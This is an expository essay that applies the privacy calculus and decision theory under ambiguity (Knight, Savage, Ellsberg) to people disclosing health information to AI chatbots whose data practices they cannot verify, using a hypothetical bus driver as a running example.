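# The privacy calculus for AI users when data practices cannot be checked

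## What AI users give up and what they cannot see

The privacy calculus is a model of why people give away personal data. It comes from information systems research, which studies how people and organisations use computer systems. According to the model, a person discloses data when the benefits they perceive exceed the privacy risks they perceive. The model is older than chatbots and fits users of AI services awkwardly, because the company that runs the service (the provider) keeps their data on its own machines, where they cannot check what happens to it. They can do little more than read the provider's promises. Whether the model predicts what these users do is an open question, and it is harder still to say whether the trade can be rational when they cannot verify the risks.

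Suppose a 41-year-old bus driver has had numb fingers for two weeks and two short spells of blurred vision. At eleven at night, with her doctor's office closed, she opens a chatbot and types out her symptoms, when they began, which pills she takes, and that her mother has multiple sclerosis. She asks whether this can wait and whether she can drive her route in the morning. Within a minute she has a list of possible causes, advice to see a doctor that week and not to drive until then, and questions to take to the appointment.

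This is not unusual. A quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, according to Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. People use them because the answer comes quickly and costs little or nothing, and sometimes because they are uncomfortable talking about the subject. The driver gets these benefits immediately, while any harm will come later, if it comes at all.

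### What she hands over and what could follow

Besides her symptoms, her prompts include her occupation, which she mentioned because she was asking about driving, and her mother's diagnosis, which is her mother's to disclose. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) points out that people tend to give chatbots details about themselves and others while doing some other task, such as getting medical advice, drafting an email or fixing code.

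She might add files, such as a photo of last year's blood test, which probably shows her name and date of birth at the top. Among people who use AI for health information, 41% told KFF, a US health policy research organisation, that they had uploaded personal medical material such as test results or doctors' notes.

Chatbots can also store memories, which are facts kept from one conversation for use in later ones. The driver may never ask for this. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that ChatGPT's memory can turn a passing symptom into a lasting diagnostic trait, so two weeks of numb fingers could stay in her profile as a neurological condition. Linked accounts add the most data for the least effort. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a service that lets US users connect Apple Health and their medical records from hospital systems.

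Once the conversation is on the provider's servers, several things could happen to it:

- The provider could train a later model on it. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini say that they train on user conversations, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), though users can change some settings.
- An employee or contractor could read it. Companies have broad access to chats that users may assume are private, as *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes.
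- The provider could keep it for a long time, particularly if something in it trips a flag.
- The provider could use it to choose advertisements, for her or for people who resemble her.
- A court could order the provider to produce it. Suppose she drives the next morning anyway and hits a cyclist. The cyclist's lawyers would very much like a record of what she knew about her eyesight the night before. EPIC's *OpenAI Launched ChatGPT Health and Quietly Moved Your Medical Records Outside HIPAA*, a post by an American privacy group, quotes a warning that litigants may find such data much easier to subpoena than a hospital's records.
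- Someone could steal it.

Most of these can happen without bad faith on the provider's part. A provider can keep every promise it has made and still have data stolen or receive a court order for it. None of these events harms the driver by itself, and training on her chat may never affect her. She is harmed only if the information reaches someone who can act on it, such as her employer, an insurer or the office that licenses bus drivers, and that person does act. Any estimate of her risk therefore has to cover both the provider's conduct and the later events that would lead to harm.

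The driver cannot watch what her doctor does with her file either, but HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds the doctor and the hospital. It typically does not cover what a person tells a chatbot, as Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen explains in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026), and the chatbot's provider can change its terms. Providers' promises give some protection. OpenAI, for instance, promises not to train its foundation models on connected medical records or on conversations that use them. A chat that uses no connected records, like the driver's, follows the user's ordinary training setting.

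### Three kinds of ignorance

Suppose a user changes a chatbot's settings to stop the provider from training on her chats. The chatbot answers her the same way whether or not the provider honours the setting, so she cannot tell from its answers whether it does. Waiting does not help much. If her insurer raises her premium next year, she cannot trace the increase to the chat, and if nothing bad ever happens, she still cannot conclude that the provider kept its word. She therefore cannot verify the practice either before or after she discloses information.

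Whether a user's conversation went into a training set is an ordinary fact. Somebody at the provider can probably look it up, and an outside auditor with enough access could too. The user doesn't know because she lacks that access.

Even the provider does not fully know what a trained model has retained from the driver's conversation. Training makes slight changes to an enormous number of numerical settings, and nobody, including the provider's engineers, can simply read her sentences off those numbers or certify that they are absent. Models do sometimes memorize training text and repeat it in response to targeted prompts, but a tester who tries to extract a sentence and fails has shown only that those particular prompts did not work. Outsiders know even less because they do not know what text the model was trained on. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders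 cannot see what data the companies remove before training or how they clean it. Access to the provider's records would show them that, but not everything the finished model can be made to repeat.

She also cannot list the future uses of what she typed. An auditor could not find them either, because they do not exist yet. Another company might buy the provider, or the provider might start selling services to insurers. Someone might work out how to detect early signs of disease from the way a person types, and her old chats would then contain medical information that she never knowingly put there.

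### Known risk, ambiguity and unawareness

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, a person faces known risk when she knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. The driver's pills are an example if the leaflet lists a one-in-a-hundred chance of a rash.

A user faces ambiguity when she knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The standard illustration is an urn of a hundred red and black balls in unknown proportion, with a prize if she draws red. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this from ordinary risk in 1921 and called it "uncertainty". As Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) point out in *Ambiguity and awareness*, Daniel Ellsberg, who introduced the word "ambiguity" in 1961, treated it as a property of a person's information. In his account, ambiguity comes in degrees, depending on the amount, type, reliability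 and consistency of that information. A user who has only a privacy policy faces more ambiguity than one who also has an inspector's report, though some of the ambiguity might return if a second inspector disagrees with the first.

Unawareness is the condition in which some possible outcomes have not occurred to her at all. Acquisti and Grossklags (2005), in *Uncertainty, Ambiguity and Privacy*, give a good example. People once posted to Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, for whoever happened to be reading at the time. Years later Google made the old archives searchable. Someone who wrote about a health problem there in 1988 had not underestimated the chance that a future employer would type their name into a search engine. They had never thought of it. (Acquisti and Grossklags use "uncertainty" for unknown outcomes, so the same word can mean different things in different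 papers.)

Of the driver's three kinds of ignorance, a hidden practice leaves her with ambiguity as long as nobody publishes how often it happens. Being unable to see something does not by itself make its probability unknown. A fair coin under a cup is hidden, and the chance of heads is still one half. If auditors regularly sampled the provider's servers and reported that one chat in a thousand went into training against the user's setting, the driver would face a known risk, even though she could not see what happened to her own chat.

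A user also has no good way to estimate the chance that a trained model will reveal something she wrote. She can name the bad outcome, such as a stranger's prompt bringing up her sentence about her mother, but she can't put a number on it. This uncertainty is especially hard to reduce because testers can count only the retained text that they manage to extract. With future uses of her data, the problem is mostly unawareness, since there are uses she can't name at all. She may realize that her list of possible uses is incomplete when she wonders what a company will do with all her data, but she still won't know what is missing.

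Trying harder helps only so much. Steele and Stefansson (2021) observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people do not control which possibilities they are aware of at a given moment, and that a new one comes as a surprise. Unawareness can also produce ambiguity. In Grant and colleagues' model, a person who has overlooked something relevant finds that more than one probability fits what she knows, and she cannot say what distinguishes them.

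Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let the chance that the driver's employer learns of her symptoms be 1 in 10,000 if the provider never sells health screening to employers, and 1 in 100 if it does. She has not thought of such a product. Both figures may then seem defensible to her, along with anything in between. Now she reads about the product in the news. She has one more possibility to worry about, but she can also give it a probability, say 1 in 10, and combine the two cases:

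0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900.

Her list of possibilities has grown, and her range of probabilities has narrowed to a single number. In the formal model, this continues until a fully aware person assigns exactly one probability to each possibility. Real people are unlikely to progress so smoothly, because discovering one use they overlooked gives them some reason to suspect there are others.

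### Describing a choice and justifying it

Arguments about the privacy calculus easily confuse two questions. The first is whether people actually weigh perceived benefits against perceived risks and disclose information when the benefits seem greater. Researchers can investigate this by asking people and observing them. The second, which observation alone cannot answer, is whether choosing this way is rational, meaning that it serves the person's own aims given the evidence available to her.

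A user can decide in the way the privacy calculus describes without having good reason to disclose, and can have good reason to disclose without deciding that way. Suppose the driver believes that a chat disappears for good when she closes the window. She weighs useful advice against a risk she takes to be zero, and she types in her symptoms. The privacy calculus describes her decision perfectly, but she had no evidence for her belief and some against it, since last week's chats are still listed at the side of her screen. Now suppose a colleague with the same symptoms types them in out of habit, without weighing anything. The privacy calculus doesn't describe his decision, but the disclosure may still suit him very well if he wants free advice and tells everyone at the depot about his ailments anyway.

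Whether a user chose rationally depends on the standard applied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the account of rationality in normative decision theory, which concerns how people ought to choose, a minimal one. It requires a person's beliefs and desires to fit together, but does not require the beliefs to be reasonable. The driver who thinks that chats disappear meets that standard, though she fails a stricter one that also takes her evidence into account. If the worry is that users cannot check what providers do, a stricter standard of this kind is the right one. Only the evidence she had that night counts, so if a thief publishes her conversation a year later, the theft does not show that she was irrational to type it.

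Confusing the two questions has consequences for policy. According to *Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2005), early economic work on privacy treated people as rational agents who were fully informed or at least knew the relevant probabilities. Many people in the policy debate likewise assumed that individuals could manage privacy trade-offs in their own best interest. On that view, the driver's disclosure is itself evidence that disclosing was good for her. This inference works only if the risk she perceived was close to the risk she ran, and she has very little information to check her perception against.

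The privacy paradox is the reported gap between people's stated concern for privacy and how readily they disclose data. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that these people are responding to uncertainty about the risk, rather than being inconsistent, as the word "paradox" suggests.

A gap of this kind does not by itself show that people are irrational, and Acquisti and Grossklags decline to say that they are. They write that what people disclose depends on what they know, how much they care, what they think they would have to give up to protect themselves, and whether they think the protection would work. The driver can sincerely tell a pollster that she worries about her medical privacy, even if she worried more about her eyes at eleven at night, with her doctor's office shut and a shift in the morning.

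## The privacy calculus model and what it predicts for AI users

In 1977 Robert Laufer and Maxine Wolfe used the phrase "calculus of behavior" for how people decide whether to reveal something about themselves. As *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) recounts, they thought of privacy as the management of information. Their calculus was an assessment of the future risks and benefits of a disclosure. They were writing about life offline, but according to Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, the risks included a person's uncertainty about whether she could still manage the information later, and the unpredictability of social and technological change. Their account therefore covers the people whose Usenet posts Google made searchable, although Google did not exist in 1977.

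Economists had a narrower idea. In 1978, the American legal scholar Richard Posner applied a rational choice model to disclosure, assuming that people reveal or hide facts to serve their preferences. He compared a person who hides discreditable facts to a seller who hides a defect in the goods. George Stigler, in a 1980 article that Cofone quotes, saw "no reason to interfere" for either side of a voluntary deal, as long as the market had ordinary competition. Buyers and sellers would then exchange the efficient amount of information, given how much each of them valued knowledge and privacy.

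Stigler's proviso is hard to meet for chatbots. Competition rewards a careful provider only if customers can tell it from a careless one, and the bus driver can't tell a company that deletes her chats from one that only says it does. Posner's comparison is also reversed here, because the provider, rather than the user, is best placed to conceal a defect.

*Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust* (Culnan and Armstrong, 1999) examined the tension between companies' use of customer data and customers' privacy. It gave the calculus its familiar form, as a rational comparison of perceived benefits with perceived risks. Culnan and Armstrong also saw that customers must rely on strangers inside an organisation, whose conduct they cannot specify or constrain, and proposed that fair procedures could make up for the lack of personal acquaintance. In their data, once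 a company explicitly told customers that it followed fair information practices, privacy concern no longer separated those willing to let it profile them from those who were unwilling. This effect depended on what customers were told, so a company that lied about its practices might have got the same result.

### Dinev and Hart's model

Tamara Dinev and Paul Hart turned the idea into a statistical model in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions* (2006). In polls at the time, Americans repeatedly said they valued their privacy, yet online sales kept rising. Dinev and Hart wanted to know what led people to buy online despite valuing their privacy.

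Their model contains five constructs, which are qualities that researchers cannot observe directly and therefore measure through several survey questions each:

- Perceived privacy risk is the perceived possibility of loss from disclosing personal information online, for instance because a seller passes it to third parties or an insider leaks it.
- Privacy concern is worry about who has access to the information and how they use it.
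- Internet trust is confidence that websites will handle personal information competently and safely.
- Personal Internet interest is the pull of what the Internet offers.
- The outcome is willingness to provide the personal information that an online transaction requires.

Dinev and Hart tested the model on 369 respondents with structural equation modelling, using a program called LISREL. One part of the method checks whether answers to the questions meant to measure a construct, such as trust, move together enough to be treated as measuring one thing. The other part estimates equations linking the constructs and gives each link a number called a path coefficient. A standardised coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which willingness shifts when one construct rises by one standard deviation and the others stay constant.

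Privacy concern reduced willingness to transact. But the combined influence of trust and interest could outweigh perceived risk. To see what "outweigh" means here, take some made-up coefficients: +0.3 for trust, +0.3 for interest, −0.2 for concern and −0.1 for risk. Someone one standard deviation above average on all four would have a predicted willingness of

0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3

standard deviations above average. She is more worried than most people and also more willing to hand over her details. Nothing about her is paradoxical on this model, since her worry did hold her back and something else pushed harder.

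The study has the usual limits of a survey. Respondents reported what they were willing to do, which may differ from what they did, and trust and willingness could be correlated partly because people who have shopped online without trouble come to trust it. A less obvious limit, as Peng and colleagues point out, is that Dinev and Hart narrowed the reasons against disclosure to people's beliefs and worries, and most later researchers followed them. This is a real loss for AI users, because it leaves out the changing technology that Laufer and Wolfe had considered, except where respondents happened to worry about it.

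### The decision rule

In its simplest form, the calculus predicts that a person discloses if

B > pL

where B is the benefit, p the probability of harm and L the size of the loss if the harm occurs. The product pL is the risk weight, the importance the harm receives in the decision.

Each symbol is measured relative to not disclosing. If the driver could have learned the same things from a free nurse line, B is only the convenience of not having to ring. Likewise, p is the extra chance of harm that this disclosure creates. If her employer already knows about her eyesight, p does not include the chance of the employer finding out.

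Suppose tonight's answer is worth $60 to her and losing her job would cost her $30,000. With the lower of the two invented probabilities from before, 1 in 10,000, pL is $3 and she should type. With the higher one, 1 in 100, it is $300 and she shouldn't. (Dollars are only a convenience. B and L can be in any unit that reflects how much she cares, as long as it is the same unit.)

With several benefits and several harms, the rule becomes

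Σ qᵢBᵢ > Σ pⱼLⱼ

where i runs over the benefits, j runs over the harms, and qᵢ is the chance that she actually gets benefit i. The chatbot's answer may be wrong, so she might give the $60 answer a probability of 0.8 and count it as $48. On the other side she might list a $3 risk to her job, a 1-in-2,000 chance of paying $10,000 more for insurance, which counts as $5, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an embarrassment she would pay $2,000 to avoid, which counts as $2. The total is $48 against $10, and she discloses.

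This sum is still correct if one data breach could cause several of the harms at once. But if two routes lead to the same harm, counting them separately can make the sum too high, since she can lose her job only once. A harm she has not thought of is missing from the right-hand side, which affects her decision in the same way as giving it a probability of zero.

Survey researchers almost never measure these quantities directly, as figures like "1 in 10,000" or "$30,000". Instead, respondents rate how far they agree with statements about how useful the service is, which stand in for B, and about how risky disclosure would be, which stand in for p and L combined. A "possibility of loss" can score high because the loss seems likely or because it would be terrible, and researchers cannot tell which from the score.

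The scores also have no common unit, so a 5 for benefit and a 4 for risk do not show that the benefit is larger. Researchers therefore usually test something weaker, namely that willingness rises with the benefit score and falls with the risk score. In a linear regression this looks like

W = a + b × (benefit score) − c × (risk score)

with b and c both positive. Peng and colleagues report an objection by Kezer and colleagues (2022), who contend that treating benefit and risk as separate variables misses the model's central claim, which is about the difference between them. The objection seems right. Imagine that half of users look only at benefits and the other half look only at risks. Nobody in this population weighs anything against anything, and the regression would still give b and c the correct signs. Kezer and colleagues propose response surface analysis, which adds squared terms and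 a product of the two scores, so that researchers can see how disclosure changes as benefit and risk move together or apart.

### Four predictions about chatbot users

When applied to a chatbot instead of an online shop, the model first predicts that people disclose more when they expect to gain more. The driver should type more at eleven at night than at noon with a doctor's appointment booked for two, because B is smaller when a doctor is available. As models become more useful, people should tell them more, even if the provider's data practices stay the same or get somewhat worse. Some evidence supports this prediction. *LLMs for health* (2026) cites work by Meng and Liu (2025) in which people who had good experiences with chatbots were more willing to self-disclose. A meta-analysis of 38 studies by Bauer and Schiffinger (2016), *Perceived Risks and Benefits of Online Self-Disclosure*,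 found that benefits increase disclosure when people share information with a crowd online, which is a different setting from a private chat.

Paying people is a less reliable way to get them to disclose information. In an experiment-like setting with an unfamiliar online seller, *Understanding situational online information disclosure as a privacy calculus* found that the effect of a monetary reward depended on whether the exchange seemed fair, and that a reward could reduce disclosure when the information had little relevance to the purchase. This is consistent with the calculus if the offer itself changes the perceived risk. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to fix a cover letter and gets an offer of three free months for linking her medical records may well wonder what the records are worth to the company.

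Under the model, higher perceived risk should lower disclosure, and Meng and Liu found that association as well. Its strength varies between studies, though, and Luu and Harrison (2026) pooled 305 empirical papers in *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns* in response to conflicting results in the literature. One reason may be that people are often thinking of a different risk from the one the researcher is studying. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), participants often worried about other people, such as peers gossiping about something sensitive, and thought less about what an AI system's operator might collect, infer, store or later do with the data. A user with similar worries might delete a chat so that her sister doesn't see it, then tell the provider something far more sensitive. Her behaviour would still fit the model, because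 the risk she perceives is that her sister will read the chat.

The model also predicts that trust will take the place of missing information. A user who cannot find out what a provider does can still have an opinion of the company. *Personalizing Privacy Protection With Individuals' Regulatory Focus* (2024) describes trust as a shortcut that simplifies decisions by making people less sensitive to information about the party they trust. If two chatbots have identical data practices, the model therefore predicts that the one with the more familiar name will receive more personal data and that its users will pay less attention to news about its privacy policy.

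The place of trust in the formula is not obvious. Dinev and Hart treated it as a separate influence on willingness to disclose, alongside perceived risk. In the decision rule it fits more naturally in p, since trusting a provider with a secret largely means thinking the provider is unlikely to misuse it. If trust works by lowering p, evidence about the provider should change the user's trust, and a scandal should reduce disclosure. But a user whose trust is more like a general liking for technology may go on disclosing much as before.

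Finally, the calculus predicts that transparency changes behaviour only by changing perceptions. If a provider cuts its storage period from thirty days to one, or extends it to five years, without users noticing, what they type should not change. Information that users do notice can have an effect. When Tsai and colleagues (2011) showed privacy information to online shoppers, the shoppers became more likely to buy from a site that protected their privacy, even at a higher price, according to *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018). But the calculus gives no reason to expect a true label to work better than a false one that people believe. It even implies that a provider that prominently discloses that staff may read chats could lose users to a rival that has the same practice but discloses it deep in a long policy.

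### Correct predictions of bad choices

All four predictions concern what users believe. To keep beliefs and evidence apart, write p′ for the driver's own estimate of the probability of harm and p for the probability that her evidence supports. The model predicts her behaviour from B > p′L. The disclosure is a good choice, by the standard of her evidence, if B > pL. (She can misjudge B and L too, but one error is enough to make the point.)

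Suppose the benefit is still $60 and the possible loss is still $30,000. If she believes the chance of the loss is 1 in 10,000 while her evidence supports 1 in 100, the model predicts that she will disclose, and she does. She accepts an expected loss of $300 for $60 of advice. A colleague who has just read an alarming news story believes the chance is 1 in 10, when his evidence supports 1 in 10,000. The model predicts that he will refuse, and he does, forgoing a benefit worth $57 after allowing for the risk. The model predicts both decisions correctly, although both are poor decisions given the evidence. A further problem with unverifiable practices is that the evidence may not support any single value of p, in which case the rule needs replacing or supplementing.

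Errors in p′ may not be random, so they may not cancel out over many users. *Information privacy and correlates* (Dinev, Xu and colleagues, 2013) developed and tested a framework in which perceived risk depends partly on the benefits a person expects. If wanting an answer makes disclosure feel safer, the benefit counts twice, once on the left-hand side of the rule and again by shrinking the right-hand side. The people who most need a chatbot's help would then most underestimate the risk of using it. This bias would affect even users who read every policy.

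The model can also become unfalsifiable if researchers infer perceived benefits and risks from the choice they are trying to explain. Suppose a researcher sees the driver type in her symptoms, concludes that she thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and counts this as confirmation. Had she refused, the researcher could have concluded that she thought the risks were greater, so no behaviour could contradict the model. A company makes the same mistake when it cites its hundreds of millions of users as proof that they are content with its data practices. Perceived benefits and risks have to be measured separately from the choice, as they were in Dinev and Hart's questionnaire.

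### Do people calculate?

Many researchers think the word "calculus" overstates how carefully people make privacy decisions. *PPM* (2016), a paper on predicting privacy choices in social networks, notes that the term makes these decisions sound calculated, although they are numerous and complex and often have unknown outcomes. It cites three obstacles to such calculation from Acquisti and Grossklags: incomplete information, bounded rationality (limits on how much a person can consider and work out) and systematic psychological deviations from rationality. A common example of the last is preferring immediate gratification to avoiding distant risks. Chatbots encourage this preference by answering in seconds.

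Dinev herself became one of the critics. In *Informing Privacy Research Through Information Systems, Psychology, and Behavioral Economics* (2015), she, Allen McConnell and Jeff Smith objected that nearly all models in the field assume deliberate, effortful thought. They wanted to add low-effort responses, in which a person reacts to a cue such as a mood, a familiar logo or the way a screen frames a question. Steudner pursues the same idea in a thesis on consumers' disclosure decisions, and in one part examines whether people rely more on low-effort processing in a particular kind of disclosure setting.

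Defenders of the calculus can answer that a model can predict people's choices without describing how they think. A physicist can predict where a bus will stop even though the driver brakes at the right distance without doing any physics. If shortcuts usually lead people to roughly the same choice as weighing would, the calculus will predict what they do.

This reply works for some disclosures and not for others. It fails when something changes people's choices without changing the benefit or the risk. If one chatbot comes with its memory feature on and another with it off, and most people keep the default, users with the same beliefs and the same stakes will disclose different amounts. One could rescue the rule by counting the effort of finding the switch, but that effort would have to be large compared with the other factors. *PPM* cites a 2011 study in which social network users' privacy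 settings matched their expectations only 37% of the time, and people often shared more than they expected. Those users had not traded privacy for anything, because they did not know they had given it up. Typing one's symptoms into a chat box is more deliberate than leaving an old photo album public, so the calculus probably describes prompts better than it describes settings.

Knijnenburg, Raybourn and colleagues (2017), in *Death to the Privacy Calculus?*, are less worried about the model's bad predictions than about what people build on it. The policy of giving users notices and choices loses much of its justification if users rarely weigh risks against benefits. They then turn to "user-tailored privacy", in which software learns a person's preferences and adjusts their privacy settings for them. A machine-learning algorithm tries to optimise the trade-off between risk and benefit, so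 a model that described how people behave is now used to prescribe what the software should do.

*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* uses written profiles to simulate individuals' privacy decisions. One of its templates describes what influences a person's attitude to privacy, how the person judges risk, which benefits sway them and how they weigh the benefits against the risk. Simulation alone is harmless enough, but an assistant could also use such a profile to decide which of the driver's records to share. If it had learned her tolerance for risk from nights when she believed that chats disappear, its choices would still be based on that belief after she had learned it was wrong, and it would make them faster than she could.

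In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the American privacy law scholar Daniel Solove disputes another inference, that people who say they value privacy and then give data away must not really value it. In Cofone's summary, the paradox is an illusion that comes from confusing particular decisions with general attitudes. The driver's view that medical privacy matters covers many situations and many people, whereas her decision at eleven at night concerns one chat.

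Findings on how privacy concern is measured fit this argument. Peng and colleagues report an analysis by Masur (2023) in which the choice of measure accounted for about 55% of the variation in results across different ways of running the analysis. Questions about concern that closely matched the behaviour predicted it more strongly and consistently than broad questions did. Researchers who ask people about privacy in general and then count blood test uploads should therefore expect a weak correlation.

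Statistical choices can also make a privacy paradox appear where there is none. In *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, Dienlin and Sun dispute a 2020 meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues that claimed to find one. They object, among other faults, that it relied only on the direct effect of privacy concern on disclosure behaviour. In an invented example, a one-unit rise in concern lowers the intention to disclose by 0.3, and a one-unit rise in intention raises actual disclosure by 0.5, all in standardised units. The indirect effect of concern is then −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15. If concern has no further influence once intention is held fixed, its direct effect is zero. A reader who looked only at the direct effect would conclude that worried people disclose as much as anyone else, when they actually disclose less.

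Solove's argument is compatible with the privacy calculus as a description of particular decisions, and arguably supports it. It is a stronger objection to Stigler's conclusion. If a disclosure shows only how someone judged one situation with the information she had, then even a million disclosures do not show that the public considers privacy law unnecessary.

### Judging the flow of data by social norms

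Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010), defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information and does not start from a trade. On this theory, a flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting. Judging a flow requires specifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality or legal compulsion.

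It is normal for the driver to tell her doctor her family history in confidence. If a chatbot provider passes the same information to an insurer, the recipient and the terms have changed. On Nissenbaum's account, this flow may be wrong even if the insurer never uses the information, and even if the driver got more than $60 worth of help that night. The privacy calculus, by contrast, gives no weight to a violation that causes no loss.

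The sentence is also about her mother, who took no part in the decision. The rule B > pL includes only the driver's own benefits and losses, so her mother's losses count only as far as the driver cares about them. In a related criticism, Peng and colleagues note that most studies of the calculus concern self-disclosure, although people constantly reveal information about one another. Contextual integrity accounts for the mother directly, as the person the information is about.

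A defender of the calculus might count the breach of a norm as one more loss, and some people surely do feel it as one. But a large enough benefit can outweigh any loss in the calculus, so a breach would always be acceptable if the chatbot were useful enough, which Nissenbaum's theory is meant to rule out.

The stronger worry about contextual integrity is that chatbots do not have settled norms yet. One person treats a chatbot as a search engine, another as a friend, and the driver almost as a nurse. Nissenbaum derives the norms from the older institution that the service resembles, so a chatbot used for medical advice would be held to the same confidentiality as a clinic. That gives a clear answer for the driver, but a much less clear one when a single conversation covers both a recipe and a divorce.

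The driver also can't use contextual integrity to decide whether to press enter, because she can't check who receives her data or on what terms. She can use it to judge the provider's conduct instead. A provider that sends medical details to an insurer has done something wrong, whether or not the person who typed them was sensible to do so.

### A calculus with ambiguity in it

In a 2017 conference paper, Moloney and Poti proposed a "revised privacy calculus" that adds bounded rationality and ambiguity to the model, and tested it with interviews and a regression on survey data. PrivacyEngine, a company that sells privacy software, summarizes the work in *A Behavioural Perspective on the Privacy Calculus Model*. According to that summary, people facing ambiguity were less willing to disclose personal information and less inclined to do anything to manage the risk. They took precautions mainly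 when the uncertainty seemed quantifiable, and otherwise regarded precautions as futile.

Suppose two users would both put the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 if pressed, but one has read several audits that agree on the figure and the other is guessing. The ordinary rule, B > pL, makes the same prediction for both, while the revised model predicts that the user who is guessing discloses less.

The model can still explain why people talk so freely to chatbots, whose data practices are very ambiguous, because it depends on the ambiguity people perceive, and Moloney and Poti found that a trusting disposition reduces it. A trusting user may not notice how little she knows, while a less trusting user may notice, type a little less, and leave the training setting unchanged because she can't tell whether it does anything.

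## Rational choice when the chance of harm is unknown

The rule B > pL requires a number for p, and a user who cannot check what a provider does may have no good way to choose one. Economists and statisticians have argued for about a century over what a rational person should do in that position. Some think she should choose the most sensible number she can and apply the rule as usual. Others think she should use a range of numbers, and they have proposed several rules for doing so, which sometimes give opposite answers.

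### What an insurer can count

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why profits exist. A business that knows what share of its ventures will fail can treat the failures as a fixed cost, like rent, and competition will push its prices down to its costs. Knight concluded that profit must come from things nobody can calculate in advance.

Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die. Insurers work out the chance of a house fire by counting fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can't calculate the chance of success or find enough similar cases to count, so he has to estimate it. Knight called the first two cases "risk" and the third "uncertainty". He thought they differed in degree, because no two buildings are exactly alike and no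 decision is completely unlike every other.

The dangers of typing symptoms into a chatbot fall at different points on this scale. Data thefts from large companies happen often enough to be counted, roughly as an insurer counts fires. Whether a particular provider will be selling health screening to employers in four years is more like the factory example.

Knight thought the distinction made no difference to what a person does in an isolated decision. In his view, the person turns an opinion into a fraction and feels about it as they would about any other probability. He thought a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Yet Knight also insisted that people act on their confidence in an opinion as much as on the opinion itself. These remarks are hard to reconcile. If confidence matters, a man who has counted fifty balls of each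 colour may well bet more than a man who is only guessing that the split is even.

### Probabilities worked out from bets

The American statistician Leonard Savage offered a way to do without the distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The basic idea is that you can tell how strongly people believe something from how they bet. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, traces this idea to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s.

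Suppose the bus driver can choose between two bets. One pays $100 if her provider has trained on her chats against her setting, and the other pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of a hundred balls. She picks the urn if fifty of the balls are red and the bet on the provider if none are. If she is indifferent between the bets when two balls are red, her probability that the provider broke its promise is 2%, even though she has no statistics about it and may never have thought of a number.

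This works only if her choices are consistent, and Savage listed conditions for that. She must be able to rank any two bets, and if she ranks one bet above a second and the second above a third, she must rank the first above the third. The event she prefers to bet on can't depend on the size of the prize. The sure-thing principle matters most here. If two options lead to the same result in some event, that result should not affect her choice between them. For example, if two chatbots would treat her the same way after a court order, she should ignore court orders when choosing between them.

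A person who meets all of Savage's conditions behaves as if she had a probability for every possible state of the world and chose the action with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

where s runs over the states, P(s) is her probability for each, and u(a, s) is how much she values the result of action a in that state. This is subjective expected utility. If there are only two states, harm and no harm, disclosing is worth

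(1 − p) × B + p × (B − L) = B − pL

and refusing is worth zero, so the simple privacy calculus is a special case. The only change is that p is now her own degree of belief. People who reason this way are usually called Bayesians, and the probabilities they start from, before any new evidence comes in, are their priors.

When data practices cannot be checked, nobody outside the provider can tell whether the driver has won her bet and should be paid the $100. This doesn't refute Savage, since the bets can be hypothetical, but it means the driver never sees one settled. A weather forecaster who says "20%" finds out the next day whether it rained, and a few hundred forecasts can make her estimates more reliable. The driver gets no such feedback to help her improve her 2% estimate.

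### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg looked for cases in which sensible people would break Savage's conditions and, after thinking about it, stand by their choices. In his best-known examples, they only had to imagine drawing a ball from an urn.

In one of them, there are two urns, each holding a hundred red and black balls. The proportion is unknown in the first, and the second holds exactly fifty of each. Most people he asked did not care which colour they bet on, in either urn, but they preferred to draw from the known urn whether they were betting on red or on black. No probabilities can fit these preferences, because someone who held them would have to believe that both red and black were more likely in the known urn, and the chances of the two colours add up to one in each urn.

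The other example tests the sure-thing principle directly. One urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. The bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. But I and II pay the same on yellow, and so do III and IV. Without the yellow column, III is the same as I, and IV is the same as II, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. People prefer I and IV because they know the odds of winning, which are one in three and two in three. With II, the chance of winning could be anything from zero to two in three.

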